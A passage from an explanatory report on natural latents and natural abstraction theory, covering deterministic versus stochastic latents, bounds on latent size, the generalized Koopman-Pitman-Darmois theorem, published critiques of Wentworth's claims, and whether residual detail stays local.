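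The conjecture is therefore true, but its proven form is too weak for the standard example. By a rough calculation for this report, two chunks of gas, each with 10¹⁸ molecules, have a stochastic natural latent with a total error of about 0.62 bits. The guarantee allows 96 times that error, or about 60 bits, and the chunks share only about 26 bits, so even a constant would satisfy it. In practice, the error can be much smaller. Rounding a temperature estimate from one chunk to steps about 3.6 times as wide as the typical disagreement between the chunks gives a total error of about 1.25 bits, roughly twice that of the stochastic latent.

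A stronger version of the conjecture is false. It required the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, with a redundancy error only a bounded number of times larger. A reader posted a counterexample in the comments, supplied by the AI model Claude Opus 5. It uses the coin with the faulty record and a latent that shows the coin 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. This latent explains 1% of the shared information and has 1% of the redundancy error of a full copy. A deterministic latent can't be blank only some of the time, so explaining even that 1% gives it the full redundancy error of 0.469 bits. Making the stochastic latent blank more often makes the ratio of the deterministic latent's error to its own arbitrarily large.

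The Lean proof also gives no practical method for finding the latent. Lorell called the written-out argument unfit for readers and hoped for a simpler proof that would construct the latent. For two chunks, someone who knows that a good deterministic latent exists may still have to search for it.

### How large a natural latent can be

In 2022, Wentworth called it "now basically proven" that the information relevant far away fits into a small summary. He later conceded that this went too far, since his theorems put no limit on the summary's size. Jenner and colleagues, who had raised the objection, agreed that small summaries are common, but thought the evidence came from examples and intuition, and advised against counting the theorems as support.

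Wentworth explained that he had treated deterministic constraints as if they implied small summaries, because familiar ones in physics, such as conservation of energy, involve only a few numbers. In hindsight, he thought this implication was arguably false in general. For example, if clerks in a line copy an encyclopedia from one another without mistakes, every step satisfies a deterministic constraint, but that constraint involves the entire text.

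Two copies of an encyclopedia are also a problem for the later definition, since their natural latent is again the whole text. But the later definition makes the size easier to calculate. For any latent Λ over two chunks,

I(X₁;X₂) − ε_med ≤ H(Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂) + 2ε_red

The lower limit holds because Λ must carry all but ε_med bits of what the chunks share. The upper limit holds because anything that can be read from both chunks is part of what they share, apart from the reading errors. Wentworth and Lorell do not give this derivation, but it follows from the same entropy rules as their main theorem. Whether a small natural latent exists therefore depends on how much the chunks share and whether any latent has small errors.

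Locality limits how much information two chunks can share. If a Markov blanket lies between them, they can't share more than the blanket holds. In a square grid of 1,000 by 1,000 tiny magnets, a single row separates the top from the bottom. The two sides contain nearly half a million magnets each but share at most 1,000 bits. This limit grows with the surface between the chunks rather than their volume. But 1,000 bits is still far more than the single bit for the direction of a strongly coupled magnet, and only the physics of the particular system can explain the rest of the reduction.

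A small latent may still be hard to use. Jenner and colleagues point out that information theory doesn't account for how information is stored. A *one-way permutation* scrambles a message in a way that is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to undo. If one chunk holds a message and the other its scrambled form, each determines the other, so the message is an exact natural latent. But someone with only the scrambled form could not practically recover the message. The translation theorem has the same limit, because Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's that nobody could compute in practice. Wentworth agreed that this was a gap and said in 2023 that it had become his main topic.

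The conditions also don't divide a latent into concepts. The patches of a spinning gear share its temperature as well as its rotation speed, so their natural latent contains both. The sum of the two, in any units, is just as redundant as either alone. Jenner and colleagues made this objection to the earlier definitions, which also put all the redundant information into a single object.

### The generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem

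Wentworth had hoped that another theorem, the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, would make the summaries easy to work with. The original version, from the 1930s, concerns independent samples from a distribution with an unknown parameter. Usually a summary that contains all the information the samples give about the parameter has to grow with the number of samples. If a summary of fixed length is enough, the distribution belongs, under some technical conditions, to the *exponential family*, which includes the Gaussian. For a Gaussian, the sum of the samples and the sum of their squares are enough, however many samples there are. The Cauchy distribution has a similar shape but much heavier tails, and no summary shorter than the sorted list of samples is enough for it.

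Wentworth extended the theorem from independent samples to sparse networks, in which each variable interacts with only a few others. Let θ be the unknown parameters, and let xᵢ stand for a small group of neighbouring variables. If a short summary of the network captures everything it reveals about θ, then

P(x | θ) = (1/Z(θ)) × exp[ u(θ) · Σ gᵢ(xᵢ) ] × Π hᵢ(xᵢ) × Π φⱼ(xⱼ, θ)

The sum and the middle product cover the ordinary groups, which depend on θ only through u(θ). u(θ) has no more components than the summary. The last product covers a fairly small set of exceptions, which can depend on θ in any way. Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Jenner and colleagues wrote out a formal proof but left some technical conditions to be clarified.

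This result can't settle the dispute about size, because it assumes a short summary. To apply it to abstraction, Wentworth needed θ to be the information that survives resampling, and the system to remain a sparse network once that information is known. The second requirement depended on the locality theorem whose proof turned out to be wrong.

Most of the summaries that matter in practice are only approximately sufficient, and an approximately sufficient summary doesn't imply an exponential form. With a large sample from a Cauchy distribution, for example, a single well-chosen estimate of the centre keeps almost all the information about it, even though no short summary keeps all of it.

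Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, was harsher about Wentworth's work as a whole. In a 2023 review he credited Wentworth with good intuitions but wrote that the technical ideas disappointed him whenever he examined them closely, and that Wentworth had oversold them. The charge of overselling is fair for the generalized theorem if it concerns the link to abstraction. The theorem is sound as a statement about networks that already have short summaries, but Jenner and colleagues reported in 2023, after private communication with Wentworth, that its relevance to abstraction was unclear.

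### Where the shared information comes from

The first view explains that detail disappears because noise and chaos wipe it out over many layers. It therefore uses facts about gears and air to explain why a gear's rotation matters across the room while the motion of its atoms does not.

A natural latent depends only on the joint distribution of the chunks, and very different processes can produce the same distribution. Suppose two houses each have two rooms whose thermometers always nearly agree. In the first house, air circulates between the rooms through an open door. In the second, the rooms are sealed and a single controller sets both heaters to the same target. If the readings have the same joint distribution in both houses, the natural latent is the same too. But closing the door would end the agreement only in the first house. Predicting this requires knowing the process, which is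 a good reason to prefer the first view when asking why an abstraction exists or when it will stop working.

But that account comes from physics, not from the Telephone Theorem, and the same physics can also explain natural latents. Any layer that separates two chunks determines their natural latent, so the latent must survive the noise between them. This explanation is compatible with the later definition but isn't part of it.

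Defenders of the later view can reply that it instead explains why a mind would use such a variable, whereas the noise in a gas doesn't by itself imply anything about minds. By the minimality result in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, the variable is the least a mind can remember about one chunk without losing accuracy about another. By maximality, it is the most a mind can know from what either chunk alone would reveal.

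This reply is strongest for a mind that needs everything the chunks share, but few minds need all of it. Someone deciding whether to wear a coat needs only two or three of the 26 bits that two chunks of gas share about the temperature. Maximality still applies, so any rough category that can be read from both chunks, such as "cold", is a function of the temperature. But minimality no longer applies, and two people may draw the line between cold and mild in different places. Convergence would then mean that they use functions of the same variable, not that they have the same concept.

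The claim that real minds learn an efficient variable also needs separate evidence. Jenner and colleagues noted in 2023 that Wentworth had no *selection theorem* for it, meaning a proof that training or evolution under stated pressures produces minds that use natural abstractions. Minimality and maximality make such a theorem easier to formulate because they specify what an efficient predictor would store, but they don't show that a learning process finds it.

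### Whether the remaining detail stays local

Wentworth's 2022 resampling theorem was supposed to guarantee that someone who knows a gear's rotation can fill in the vibrations of one small region by looking only at the regions next to it, but its proof failed. The conditions for a natural latent don't guarantee this, because they make whole chunks independent of one another but don't specify how the parts of a single chunk are related.

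An exact natural latent can even destroy locality inside a chunk. In an example added here, 100 lamps stand in a ring, each on or off at random. Somebody builds a second ring by copying the first, then tossing a coin for each pair of neighbouring lamps and flipping both lamps if it lands heads. Every step involves only neighbours. Flipping two lamps never changes whether the number of lit lamps is odd or even, but the coin tosses randomise everything else. The natural latent between the rings is therefore the single bit that records whether this number is odd or even, and it satisfies both conditions exactly.

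The lamps in the first ring are independent until this bit is known. Once it is known, all 100 depend on each other. Any 98 of the others give no information about a particular lamp, but all 99 together determine it. The left and right halves of the ring then share one bit of information, however large the ring is. A researcher who filled in the details one neighbourhood at a time would get them wrong half the time.

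The problem arises only when the border between the chunks contains many variables. In a simple chain, a single variable separates the chunks, and an exact natural latent must be a function of that variable, so fixing the latent still leaves a chain. In a solid or a gas, the border is a surface with a vast number of variables, and a latent might depend on all of them at once, as the odd-or-even bit does. Temperature happens not to cause this problem. At a fixed temperature, the standard formula for the probability of a gas's microscopic state is a product of factors that each involve one molecule or a few close together, so the molecules still affect one another only locally.
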